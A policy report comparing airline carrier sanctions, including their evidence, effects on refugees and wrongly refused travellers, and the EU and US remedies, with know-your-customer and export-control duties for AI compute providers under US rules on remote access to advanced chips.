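The table shows what happens to an error from the first look-up to the border. The last three rows describe ETIAS and will apply only once it starts.

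| What goes wrong | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The entry rule in the database is out of date, and the airline boards a passenger without the right document | The airline, unless it has a defence |
| An impostor travels on someone else's genuine passport | The airline, unless it has a defence |
| CBP validates the documents, but an officer refuses entry for another reason | The airline pays for the return flight |
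| CBP fails to match a valid document, and the airline refuses the passenger | The traveller loses the trip and the airline may lose the fare |
| The EU's system fails and the airline can't send a query | No penalty on the airline |
| The airline's own connection fails | The exemption does not cover this, and the airline must report a prolonged fault |
| The system returns "OK" for a passenger who has no valid authorisation | Unclear |

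The last case is realistic, because airlines query a copy of the system, which eu-LISA updates at least once a day, so an authorisation that an official cancels in the morning could still produce an "OK" at noon. The regulation penalises airlines for carrying a traveller without a valid authorisation and does not expressly excuse an airline that received the wrong answer. But it requires eu-LISA to keep a log of every query and reply for two years, partly to settle disputes. The airline could therefore prove that it asked and received an "OK", which ought to count heavily in its favour.

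If a wrong "Not OK" leads an airline to refuse an eligible traveller, no officer ever meets that traveller, and the state owes the airline nothing under these rules. An airline therefore has good reason to refuse a passenger after a doubtful "Not OK", even though the ETIAS regulation does not treat that reply as a decision to refuse entry.

### What the state supplies

States make the airline's duty possible by supplying five things. The businesses between AI models and their users have only some of them.

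Passports have a standard machine-readable format, so an airline agent can scan any compliant passport, whichever country issued it. A compute provider or model-access intermediary can ask for the same passport, but it shows only identity and nationality. No comparable document shows where a customer is, who ultimately owns a company, or whether anyone has approved the customer's purpose.

CBP's *Carrier Information Guide* lists the documents that each type of traveller needs, and includes sample documents and a table of offences that carry fines. CBP has issued it in ten languages, according to its archived page *For Travel Industry Personnel*. Similarly, compute providers can read the export regulations, and intermediaries can read each developer's usage policy and list of supported regions. But the developers' rules differ, and there seems to be no equivalent of Timatic, the database airlines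 use to check document requirements, that combines them into one answer for each customer.

**A query service.** Neither kind of business can submit a customer's details and get back an "OK" for a particular chip or model. Both can automatically search a combined list of sanctioned and restricted parties that US government agencies publish, but it lists people and companies to refuse, so a customer's absence from it proves very little.

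An airline unsure about a passenger can ask a hotline or liaison officer. CBP's regional liaison groups answer airlines' questions at any hour, according to its notice on electronic passports. CBP also posts advisory officers at some foreign airports. Airlines should send boarding questions to either, according to a 2022 notice published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2022). The EU's help desk also runs around the clock, but it mostly directs airlines to existing information when their questions aren't technical. A compute provider can put an export question to the US Commerce Department, but a written opinion can take weeks. An intermediary can ask the model's developer, but the developer has no duty to answer while the customer waits.

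**Officers examine the documents of every passenger on arrival,** and they are collecting more evidence than before. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025) set final rules for biometric checks of foreigners entering and leaving the United States, and the EU's Entry/Exit System does similar work. Compute providers and intermediaries have no equivalent. A developer may trace suspicious requests to one of a gateway's customers, but it is looking for misuse, so an ineligible person who asks ordinary questions may never attract attention.

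## Have airline fines worked, and who has been wrongly turned away?

Border officers examine every arriving passenger, so a government can count the improperly documented passengers whom airlines bring in and see whether the number falls when it raises the fine. Few governments have published such counts over a long period. The most useful figures come from the United States in the 1990s and Ireland in the 2020s. Both show the number falling, which fits the view that fines make airlines check more carefully, but both governments made other changes in the same years. No government seems to publish a count of eligible travellers whom airlines refused by mistake, so evidence about them comes from court cases, interviews and inference.

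### What the official counts show

The Immigration and Naturalization Service, in *Suspension of Privilege To Transport Aliens to the United States* (1998), reported that the number of fines for bringing in passengers who had destroyed their documents in flight fell from about 3,000 in fiscal year 1992 to about 1,200 in 1995. It attributed the drop mostly to Congress tripling the fine in 1990, which led airlines to start training their agents at foreign airports to examine documents.

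That explanation is plausible, but the figures only weakly support it. They start after the fine had gone up, so there is no earlier level to compare them with. They also count fines, which depend on what officials choose to pursue. The Service had a long-standing policy of not fining an airline over a forged document unless the forgery was so poor that airline staff could reasonably have spotted it. So if a traveller presented a good forgery on landing instead of destroying a passport in flight, the airline would not have been fined and the case would not have been counted.

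The policy also made the American regime more lenient in practice than the Board of Immigration Appeals implied when it called a carrier "in effect, an insurer". In the four years before the 1998 notice, the Service warned only two airlines that it might fine them over passengers with fraudulent documents, and it fined neither.

Government training overlapped with the higher fine. At New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK), inspectors began training airline staff in 1992, when large numbers of passengers were destroying their documents in flight and asking for asylum on landing. By April 1999 they had trained 2,187 agents who worked at foreign airports, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *INS and Airline Industry Relations* (2000). Participating airlines reported refusing boarding to more than 1,550 people. One foreign airline reported stopping 360 passengers with fraudulent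 documents in fiscal year 1999 alone, and credited help from JFK.

Airlines volunteered these numbers and had a reason to, since a list of intercepted passengers counts in their favour when they apply for reduced fines. The Office of the Inspector General also criticised the Service for not evaluating whether its training worked. We cannot tell from the totals how many of the 1,550 had a right to travel or would have asked for asylum.

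Ireland has published figures for arrivals as well as fines. In 2022, the peak year, officials refused entry to 4,968 people who had no travel documents, according to Western People's *Numbers refused entry to State at Dublin airport without travel documents*. Arrivals at Dublin without the correct documents fell by a third in 2023, according to the Irish government's *Minister McEntee increases penalties for carriers* (2024). Western People reports that refusals fell by 30 per cent in 2024, although Dublin Airport handled 4 per cent more passengers. Together, the two falls put the 2024 number at a little under half the 2022 level. The Irish Times' *Airlines and ferry firms fined more than 5m since 2019* (2024) gives a similar result from a separate count, with 1,590 undocumented arrivals in the first eight months of 2024, a pace of about 2,400 a year.

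Ireland fined airlines 958 times in 2022, for a total of €1,102,500, and 918 times in the first eleven months of 2023, for a total of €1,476,000, according to the Irish Examiner's *Airlines fined €2.5m in last two years*. In 2022, the government issued about one fine for every five people it refused for lack of documents, and the average fine was about €1,150.

Arrivals had already halved by the time the government raised the maximum fine to €5,000 in the second half of 2024, so the decline began under the old fines. Officers also met passengers at aircraft doors about 4,500 times in the first half of 2024, and police arrested 115 people in those six months for arriving without documents. Justice minister Helen McEntee credited the fines together with work at Irish and foreign airports, according to Newstalk's *Airlines to face increased fines for bringing people to Ireland without documentation*.

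Door checks help when a passenger shows an acceptable passport at check-in and destroys it during the flight. A fine can't prevent this, however careful it makes airline staff at the departure airport, but an officer at the aircraft door at least knows which flight the person came on.

Fewer figures are available for the rest of the EU. In 2025 the European Commission surveyed member states through the European Migration Network, which collects information on migration policy. *Ad Hoc Query on application of EU rules on carriers' liability*, a summary by the network's Belgian office, reports that states issue far fewer fines than refusals, because most fine only for missing passports or visas. Germany made carriers take back 1,606 people in 2023 and 1,319 in 2024, a fall of 18 per cent that could have many causes. Belgium recovered €688,517 from carriers in 2024 for housing insufficiently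 documented passengers, at €240 per person per day. That covers nearly 2,900 nights' accommodation, and such return costs can matter as much to an airline as the fine.

Airlines complain that they learn little from being charged. In an IATA survey of 49 airlines and 22 border authorities, 40 of the airlines said authorities did not tell them why they had refused a passenger, as Corry (2026) reported in *'€12k fines with no clarity'*. The average cost of a refused passenger ranged from about $4,000 in North Asia to $14,000 in Europe. IATA published the results in October 2026 as part of a campaign to make governments bear more of the cost, which is reason for some caution about the averages. But the complaint about reasons matters for whether fines work, because an airline that hears only that an officer refused its passenger can't tell whether its agent missed a forged visa or the officer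 doubted the traveller's holiday plans, and better checking would fix only the first problem.

### What researchers found

*Implications of "Third-Party" Involvement in Enforcement* (Gilboy, 1997) is the closest study of how the regime works from day to day. Janet Gilboy, a researcher at the American Bar Foundation, spent 102 days, or about 700 hours, at a large US airport, where she observed and interviewed the 18 inspectors who questioned doubtful arrivals. The dated interviews run from late 1988 to early 1990, so they predate the $3,000 fine.

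The law obliged an airline to take back any inadmissible passenger on its next available flight, but inspectors still needed favours from the airlines because they badly wanted refused passengers to leave the same day. A person who spent the night in detention might change their mind about going home voluntarily and demand a hearing, or have a relative call a politician. One inspector described a traveller whom the Service let in for a short stay after his father reached someone in Washington. Detention money was also short at times, and inspectors thought a night in jail was too harsh for some passengers, such as a worker whose company had obtained the wrong visa.

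An airline with a full flight could delay returning an inadmissible traveller rather than remove a paying passenger to make room for one who paid nothing. If its last flight had left, inspectors could ask it to give the return ticket to a competitor with a later flight, though the law did not require this. The two sides therefore did each other favours, and Gilboy concluded that this dependence affected how inspectors handled suspected inadmissible travellers. The number of fines may be an unreliable measure of carrier sanctions, because officials who rely on a company's goodwill may not treat every violation alike.

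Gilboy compares the inspectors with British police investigating money laundering, who had to stay on good terms with banks because they wanted more help than the law required. A year later, *Compelled Third-Party Participation in the Regulatory Process* (Gilboy, 1998) examined how legal duties and culture affect noncompliance by companies that the state compels to help with enforcement.

*The privatisation of immigration control through carrier sanctions* (Scholten, 2015) examines Dutch and British carriers. It draws on legislation, case law, policy papers and parliamentary debates from the 1980s onwards, interviews with a limited number of officials, experts and carriers, and some on-site observation. Staring (2014) reviewed the doctoral thesis behind the book in *On responsibilisation and remote border control instruments*. Carriers in both countries resisted at first, and the governments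 overcame this partly by moving from punishment towards cooperation agreements. How far a carrier cooperated depended on how close it was to the state, on political or media pressure after particular events, and on whether it saw the penalty as criminal, as in the Netherlands, or civil, as in Britain.

Those findings suggest that the fine is only part of why carriers came to comply. They do not measure how much compliance reduced irregular arrivals. Staring also criticizes the study for covering the two countries unevenly and interviewing no passengers.

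Theodore Baird (2017) compiled the first comparison of the yearly numbers and costs of carrier sanctions in ten European countries, covering 2000 to 2014. He found a "puzzling variation" over time and between states, due partly to unreliable data. Showing that countries with heavier fines had fewer improperly documented arrivals would require consistent records of both, and European governments had not kept consistent records even of the fines.

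### Visas, passports and databases

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to separate the effect of fines from the effect of visa rules, because an airline can be fined for carrying someone without a visa only if the destination requires one. When a government imposes a visa requirement on a nationality, airlines begin refusing citizens of that country who have no visa. If arrivals then fall, the visa rule and the fine have caused the fall together. The fine gives airlines a reason to stop travellers who could otherwise fly without a visa and claim asylum at the border, and the visa rule gives airlines something to check besides a passport.

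Machine-readable passports, passenger lists sent before departure and automatic checks of visa numbers have also made it harder to board with bad papers, whatever the size of the fine. Since 1990 the American fine has risen only with inflation, while the checks have changed greatly. Any improvement since the 1990s is therefore more likely to come from better checks than from a harsher penalty, although the fine may be why airlines joined the voluntary checks.

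There is good evidence that carrier sanctions changed what airlines do. Airlines trained thousands of agents, signed agreements and refused passengers, and they had little other reason to do so. But the evidence is too weak to estimate how many irregular arrivals the fines prevented.

### People who flee without documents

Refugee lawyers object that the system stops the wrong people. Someone escaping persecution may be unable to ask their own government for a passport, and consulates are unlikely to give a tourist visa to a person who plans to stay. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, states may not penalise refugees for entering without permission if they come directly from danger, report promptly and have good cause. States also may not return refugees to a place where they face persecution. A person turned away by an airline never reaches an officer who could apply those rules. Erika Feller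 made this objection in the *International Journal of Refugee Law* in 1989, and Tilman Rodenhäuser repeated it there in 2014.

The check-in agent has no training in asylum law, no power to grant protection and only a few minutes to decide. The agent also works in the country the traveller may be trying to leave, where explaining the danger aloud could increase it. Morgades-Gil (2017), in *Forced Migration Management and the Right to Access to an Asylum Procedure*, describes the result as an implicit delegation of migration control to private companies. Scholten found that these companies make no exceptions for passengers who claim asylum, and concluded that governments know this but appear to accept it as a kind of collateral damage.

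States have several replies. One relies on the Refugee Convention, which defines a refugee as someone outside their own country. By that definition, a person stopped at their home airport is not yet a refugee, and nothing in the Convention obliges a state to help people travel. This argument is legally respectable but has two gaps. International human rights law separately protects the right to leave any country, and many travellers are already abroad when an airline refuses them, in a transit country that may send them back.

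European states also point to exceptions in their laws, such as France's waiver of the fine when a passenger is admitted on an asylum claim. The Commission's 2025 survey found that an asylum application often rules out a fine in other member states too. The United States is harsher because admitting the passenger does not cancel the fine.

These waivers protect airlines better than they protect refugees. An airline learns only after the flight whether its fine will be waived, and its agent can't predict the decision. With a fare of €500 and a fine of €5,000, carrying a passenger without papers would be profitable only if the chance of a waiver were above 90 per cent, even before counting the risk of having to fly the passenger back. To give every asylum seeker the benefit of the doubt, the airline would also need to tell its staff how to recognise one. Refusing everyone without papers is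 cheaper and simpler, which fits Scholten's finding.

A waiver would do more if the airline could get it before departure, for instance by calling an official of the destination state who could clear the passenger to travel. States have liaison officers at some airports, but their main task is to help airlines spot bad documents.

Spijkerboer and Baird (2019) argue in *Carrier Sanctions and the Conflicting Legal Obligations of Carriers* that the sanctions help perpetuate the denial of protection to refugees, and their deaths, and that airlines share the responsibility even though the law compels them to check passengers. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Young's model, in which people who contribute to an unjust system share a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame.

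The other argument criticises the state. *Examining hidden coercion at state borders* calls carrier sanctions "hidden coercion" and argues that they would be unjustifiable even if states were entitled to coerce people at their borders. The argument has some practical force, because a traveller refused by a border officer in the EU must receive a written decision with reasons and a right of appeal, while a traveller refused at check-in usually gets neither. Defenders could answer that a visa applicant already had a decision from a consulate, and that the airline only checks for the result. That answer works for someone whom the consulate refused, but not for someone who could never safely apply or whose valid papers the check-in agent misread.

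### Did travellers switch to more dangerous routes?

Critics also argue that people whom airlines refuse take more dangerous routes instead. In *Step two*, Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, calls carrier sanctions a key reason why so many refugees reach the EU on foot or in unseaworthy boats. *How are Migrants, Especially Male Asylum Seekers, Deterred from Safe Journeys* (2021) similarly argues that closer scrutiny of documents pushed people towards dangerous routes to Britain.

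Scholten reached the same conclusion from the British side of the study. As carriers checked more documents, fewer undocumented people travelled as paying passengers and more hid in or under vehicles. Calais is the best illustration. After the Red Cross opened a shelter at nearby Sangatte in 1999, its residents repeatedly broke into the rail terminal to board trains to England. The authorities closed the shelter in December 2002, and other camps then grew up nearby. The crossing was short and cheap, so the checks by train and ferry companies, and later by British officers stationed in France, were clearly part of what kept these people from buying tickets.

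This is reasonable evidence that displacement happens, but poor evidence of how much. The mechanism is plausible, because hardly anyone would hide under a lorry if they could take a seat on a ferry. But Scholten interviewed no passengers, and none of these works counts the people who tried to fly, were refused and then took a boat. The number of people on dangerous routes also depends on wars, smugglers' prices and policing, and any system that enforced visa rules would close the air route to most of them. The research doesn't establish that carrier sanctions caused a particular death or a particular share of boat crossings.

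The evidence on forged documents is weaker still. Predictably, some travellers who couldn't board without papers bought false ones, as the 360 passengers reported by one airline show. But in 1998 the US immigration service said that about 4 per cent of the people it found inadmissible at airports had fraudulent documents. That could mean that few people switched to forgeries, that airlines caught most of them abroad, or that good forgeries went undetected.

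The European Commission regards carriers' liability as an important tool against smuggling, since a smuggler can't simply put a client on a scheduled flight. But people who can't board a flight have more need of a smuggler. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

### Eligible travellers who met a refusal

A traveller with every right to enter can also lose a trip because an agent has misread the rules. Suspicion is unreliable too. At the airport Gilboy studied, inspectors examined about 1,600 foreign nationals a day, took 35 to 40 aside for further questions, and found only one or two of those inadmissible. Even trained officers with time to ask questions admitted about 19 in 20 of the people they had doubted. The ratio would not carry over exactly to a check-in desk, because airlines had already screened these passengers and many of the doubts concerned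 plans to work, which an agent need not judge. But an agent who refused everyone who seemed doubtful would probably refuse many more eligible travellers than ineligible ones.

In the EU, a traveller wrongly turned away can claim compensation. Regulation 261/2004 sets fixed sums of €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on distance, for passengers denied boarding against their will. The airline owes nothing if it had "reasonable grounds" for refusing, and the regulation lists inadequate travel documents as an example. If airlines could decide for themselves what counted as inadequate, they could use this exception to avoid compensating travellers they had wrongly turned away.

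*D. Z. v Blue Air* (2020), decided by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, concerned a citizen of Kazakhstan who lived in Cyprus. In September 2015, D. Z. went to Larnaca airport to fly to Bucharest for accountancy examinations, carrying a passport, a valid Cypriot residence permit and a written reply from the Romanian foreign ministry stating that holders of such a permit needed no visa for a short stay. The airline's agent contacted Blue Air's ground staff in Bucharest, who answered that D. Z. could not enter without a Romanian visa. The agent refused boarding because Blue Air might otherwise have had to fly D. Z. straight back and pay a penalty. D. Z. asked for the reasons in writing but did not get them.

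D. Z. sued Blue Air in a Cypriot court for the price of the ticket, the hotel cancellation fee, the examination fees, wages lost during study leave and non-material harm. Blue Air relied on its terms of carriage, which excluded liability for passengers' documents. The Cypriot court referred five questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Romania had chosen to recognise Cypriot permits, so it had to admit their holders. D. Z. could have enforced that right against Romania but not against Blue Air, because an airline isn't an arm of the state. Border guards examine documents for forgery, ask about money and plans, and assess threats, whereas the airline only has to check that the passenger holds the required documents. France's Constitutional Council made much the same distinction when it upheld the French fines.

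But an airline can't justify its refusal by saying that the destination has refused entry unless the authorities there have issued a written decision with reasons, since the passenger would otherwise lose the right to appeal. If the passenger challenges the refusal, a court decides whether the documents were adequate. The Court also held that an airline can't use its standard terms to avoid liability.

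On the facts described, the Court of Justice saw no reasonable grounds for the refusal, though it left the final decision to the Cypriot court. The refusal came from the airline's own misunderstanding, which it seemed the airline could have avoided, since nobody had checked the Bucharest staff's answer against the published rules or established that it came from a competent authority. Because the Court gave weight to the fact that the mistake was avoidable, an airline that refused someone because of a wrong official reply would have a better defence. It is uncertain whether a mistaken "Not OK" from the EU's carrier interface would be enough, particularly as the instructions to airlines require a manual check after that reply.

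The standard compensation for wrongly refusing a passenger is small next to the fine for carrying one without proper documents. A passenger refused on the Larnaca to Bucharest route, which is under 1,500 kilometres, is owed €250, while Belgian fines start at around €2,000 even for carriers that have signed an agreement with the authorities. The passenger may claim more for actual losses. In an earlier case, also against Blue Air, passengers who reached their jobs in England five days late sought lost wages on top of the standard €400, and they could pursue such losses under national or international law, according to Bird & Bird's *Passenger compensation for denied boarding*. But such a claim takes evidence, time and usually a lawyer, whereas the government can fine an airline without suing.

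The Blue Air ruling also doesn't help people without papers. An asylum seeker whom an airline turns away for lacking a visa does have inadequate documents, and the regulation accepts that as a ground for refusing boarding. Compensation corrects an airline's mistakes about the rules but doesn't change the rules.

The EU agreed in June 2026 on the first major overhaul of the regulation since its adoption. Airlines had spent 13 years arguing for weaker passenger rights, but lawmakers largely resisted, according to *Europe's New Rules Leave Airlines With the Same €8 Billion Problem* (Smith, 2026).

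### The same mistake under American law

The United States has no equivalent remedy. Its federal rules on denied boarding, in part 250 of the transport regulations, require compensation when an airline oversells a flight and leaves someone behind. They don't cover a passenger refused because the airline misread a visa rule, and they apply only to flights leaving US airports. Most document checks for entry to the United States take place abroad.

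A passenger can still sue the airline for breaking the ticket contract, but airlines' terms usually make the passenger responsible for documents, and no federal rule invalidates those terms as the European regulation does. Federal law pre-empts most claims against airlines under state consumer statutes. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on liability in international air travel, provides compensation for delay, but American courts have disagreed about whether refusing to carry someone at all counts as delay. If the refusal was discriminatory, the passenger can complain to the Department of Transportation, which may penalise the airline but does not award damages.

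The European rules cover every flight leaving the EU, and flights into the EU on European airlines, so they apply to some journeys to and from the United States. The table assumes that the passenger's documents were valid, that the flight had spare seats, and that the sums in the 2004 regulation apply.

| Journey on which the airline wrongly refuses | EU fixed compensation | US fixed compensation |
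|---|---|---|
| Paris to New York, any airline | €600 | None |
| New York to Paris, European airline | €600 | None |
| New York to Paris, American airline | None | None |
| Bogotá to Miami, American airline | None | None |

The Bogotá passenger's options depend on the ticket contract and on Colombian law. The American airline pays the full fine if it wrongly accepts that passenger, but if it wrongly refuses, it refunds a ticket at most, unless the passenger is willing to sue.

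## What must companies that rent out computing power check?

An airline that brings a passenger without a visa into the US owes the government $7,093. Until November 2026, a compute provider that rented advanced AI chips to a Chinese company usually faced no fine, although selling that company the same chips without a licence was illegal. The Commerce Department now requires licences connected with the largest of these rentals. No federal rule yet requires compute providers in general to identify their customers, although the government has been trying to write one since 2021.

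### Renting a chip that one may not buy

Since October 2022, US export rules have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. A company in Shanghai that can't get the chips can open an account with a data centre in another country, upload its code and data, train a model on the chips there and download the result. This gives the company most of the benefit of owning the chips, even though they never enter China.

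The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to computing power equal to about 1 million H100s, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power. In its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, uses a reported figure of 670,000 to calculate that renting could raise China's AI computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026. The Commerce Department has not published its own count.

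Export rules did not cover renting out computing power because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, decided long before the AI boom that renting was not exporting. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions. In 2009 the bureau held that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer creates on its machines and sends abroad. In 2011 it said the provider needs no licence for foreign IT staff who can see such data. In 2014 it held that a customer who runs software in the cloud without downloading it has not received an export.

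This was sensible for ordinary software. If every log-in from abroad had counted as a possible export, a company selling online accounting software would have had to screen every session. But the bureau's reasoning worked badly for AI chips, because a customer who wants to train a model doesn't need to possess the hardware.

### Rules about who the customer is

The first attempt to make compute providers check their customers targeted foreign hackers, not AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 in response to hackers who rent American servers, attack American targets from them and move on before investigators can trace the account. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules making US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented processors, storage and networks on which customers run their own software) verify foreign customers' identities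 and keep records. It also allowed the department to restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign people or places.

Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for frontier AI in an October 2023 paper. They argued that controlling rentals of computing power can be more precise than controlling chip sales. A government can't easily recover a chip after a sale, but a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend the account at any time.

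Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a threshold of computing power high enough not to affect ordinary customers, and revise it as the technology changed. Above that threshold, providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need enough expertise to design the scheme with the industry, give providers clear criteria and enforce the rules. It would also have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, or customers could switch to providers abroad.

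Egan and Heim also wanted the reports to warn the government of sudden advances in AI, a purpose that carrier sanctions don't have.

Later that month, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the department to also require US providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department defined such models, the order set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used.

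The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 combined the two orders. If a robotics company in São Paulo wanted an account with an American compute provider, the provider would have to collect its name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses, and verify its identity. The provider would also have to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25 per cent of it or exercise substantial control over it. If the company started a training run large enough to be covered by the rule, the provider would have 15 days to report it. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the company's measures for protecting the finished model.

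If the company had come through a foreign reseller, the American provider would have to make sure the reseller ran equivalent checks, and drop it if it did not. Each provider would certify its identification programme to the department every year. The department could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider had a good programme for detecting and deterring abuse.

As in banking, providers would be penalised for lacking a procedure, so a provider with a sound programme would have a good defence if a forger deceived it. Industry groups objected that serious criminals would use stolen identities, and that legitimate foreign customers might prefer a non-American provider that asked fewer questions. Both objections have some force, but stolen identities cost criminals money and leave investigators a record to work from.

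The proposal never took effect. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. Executive Order 13984 still seems to be in force, so the department could adopt the identity checks, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The Cloud Security Act, a more recent bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, is much milder. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could choose not to look for misuse without breaking any rule.

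### Rules about where the chip goes

The government has made more progress by regulating chips, which export law already covers. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and for the first time controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains.

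Under the rule, data centre operators could apply for advance approval as "validated end users" and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment, if they met security and other conditions. The rule also included a warning to American providers that a foreign customer who trained a sufficiently powerful model on their machines would probably send the weights to its home country, which could be an unlicensed export.

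Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it for another eighteen months. In the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, Representative Gabe Amo complained that the decision had left no clear safeguards against remote access.

On the day it dropped the rule, the department issued guidance on AI training. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a compute provider if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Separate guidance listed warning signs, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough electricity to run the chips.

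The May 2025 guidance applied existing law and created no general duty to check customers. It also depended on the provider knowing what a model was for, which a customer can easily hide. The department does not seem to have withdrawn the guidance, but a stricter rule now covers large rentals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the diffusion rule. The bureau skipped the usual notice and comment, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), but it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments. "Super intelligence" is the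 current administration's official term for AI.

The bureau attached a condition to the chips instead of declaring that renting is exporting. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The model's purpose no longer matters, except that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

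"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

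12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre could therefore rent 700 H100s to a Beijing company without reaching the threshold, but not 800. The threshold is far below the level at which the 2024 proposal would have required a report. Even at full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule covers many customers who are nowhere near training a frontier model, but a company can't avoid it by understating its plans, because the threshold is based on capacity.

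The count covers linked data centres that share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. The owner or operator of a data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

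The current duties of a compute provider outside the United States are therefore fairly clear. The provider must establish where each large customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, look for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, and add up how much computing power those customers use. It doesn't have to check each user's nationality, so a Chinese citizen working for a French company does not trigger the rule.

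A data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company seems to fall outside the rules on exports and in-country transfers, because the chips never leave the United States and export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within one foreign country. The 2024 proposal would have covered that provider. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that other restrictions still apply to it, since Americans may need a licence to support certain activities abroad or to deal with people under sanctions.

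### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate the rental itself. The House passed it as H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The full text, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), mostly inserts the words "remote access" into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law on which the export rules are based.

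Remote access means a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US export jurisdiction from a different location. It counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. US jurisdiction covers everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere and some foreign products made with American technology, so it would cover the Virginia data centre.

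The next clauses would add remote access to the activities that the President must control and the Commerce Department may prohibit or license. The penalty clauses would let the department bar an offender from remotely accessing controlled items or providing such access. The duty could therefore fall on the customer, the compute provider or both. The bill would create no new fine but would extend existing export penalties to remote access.

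A final section requires the department to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy. The committees could not veto a rule.

No one would have to check anything under the Act until the department wrote regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence. Latham & Watkins note that these could cover much more than AI chips, or only a narrow group of users. As supporters argue, this breadth would give the department flexibility to respond to new technology without returning to Congress, but Congress would be approving a power without knowing how the department would use it.

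Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. Its text is narrower than the House bill's. This comparison is based on the House text and the accounts of IAPS and Latham & Watkins.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
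| Which items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which sets out items that may need a licence |
| Which services | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud services | Infrastructure as a service |
| Which dangers | Any use that the Secretary judges a serious risk | Examples include models that help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance |

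Even a cosponsor of the bill, Representative Michael Baumgartner, has confused the two versions. He told the House that the definition applied to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which is true of the Senate's text. The text before the House applies to any "foreign person", which would include a Canadian.

The main dispute is over which services the Senate text should cover. A company that wants to train a model can rent bare machines and install its own software (infrastructure as a service), or use a managed service, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies data and settings (platform as a service). IAPS argues that the Senate text would cover the first arrangement and miss the second, even if the same company trained the same model on the same chips. It recommends adding platform services, including any managed service that lets a customer train, adjust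 or run an AI model.

That recommendation is persuasive, because otherwise a provider could avoid the law by adding a layer of management software. It is harder to decide whether to include software as a service, where the customer only uses a finished product. The House text appears to cover it, which could let the department control access to American AI models as well as chips. IAPS warns against giving the executive sweeping power over ordinary software. But it also thinks Congress could use the bill to define what the department may do about models, which the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models left unclear.

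The Senate does not seem to have passed either text. At the end of July, Freshfields reported that the bill was awaiting a Senate vote and might become law as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that defence bill on 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the text contains the three chip-export measures named in that title. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them, though the report may not list every provision. The November rule may have made the Act less urgent, but a later administration could withdraw that rule more easily than it could repeal a statute.

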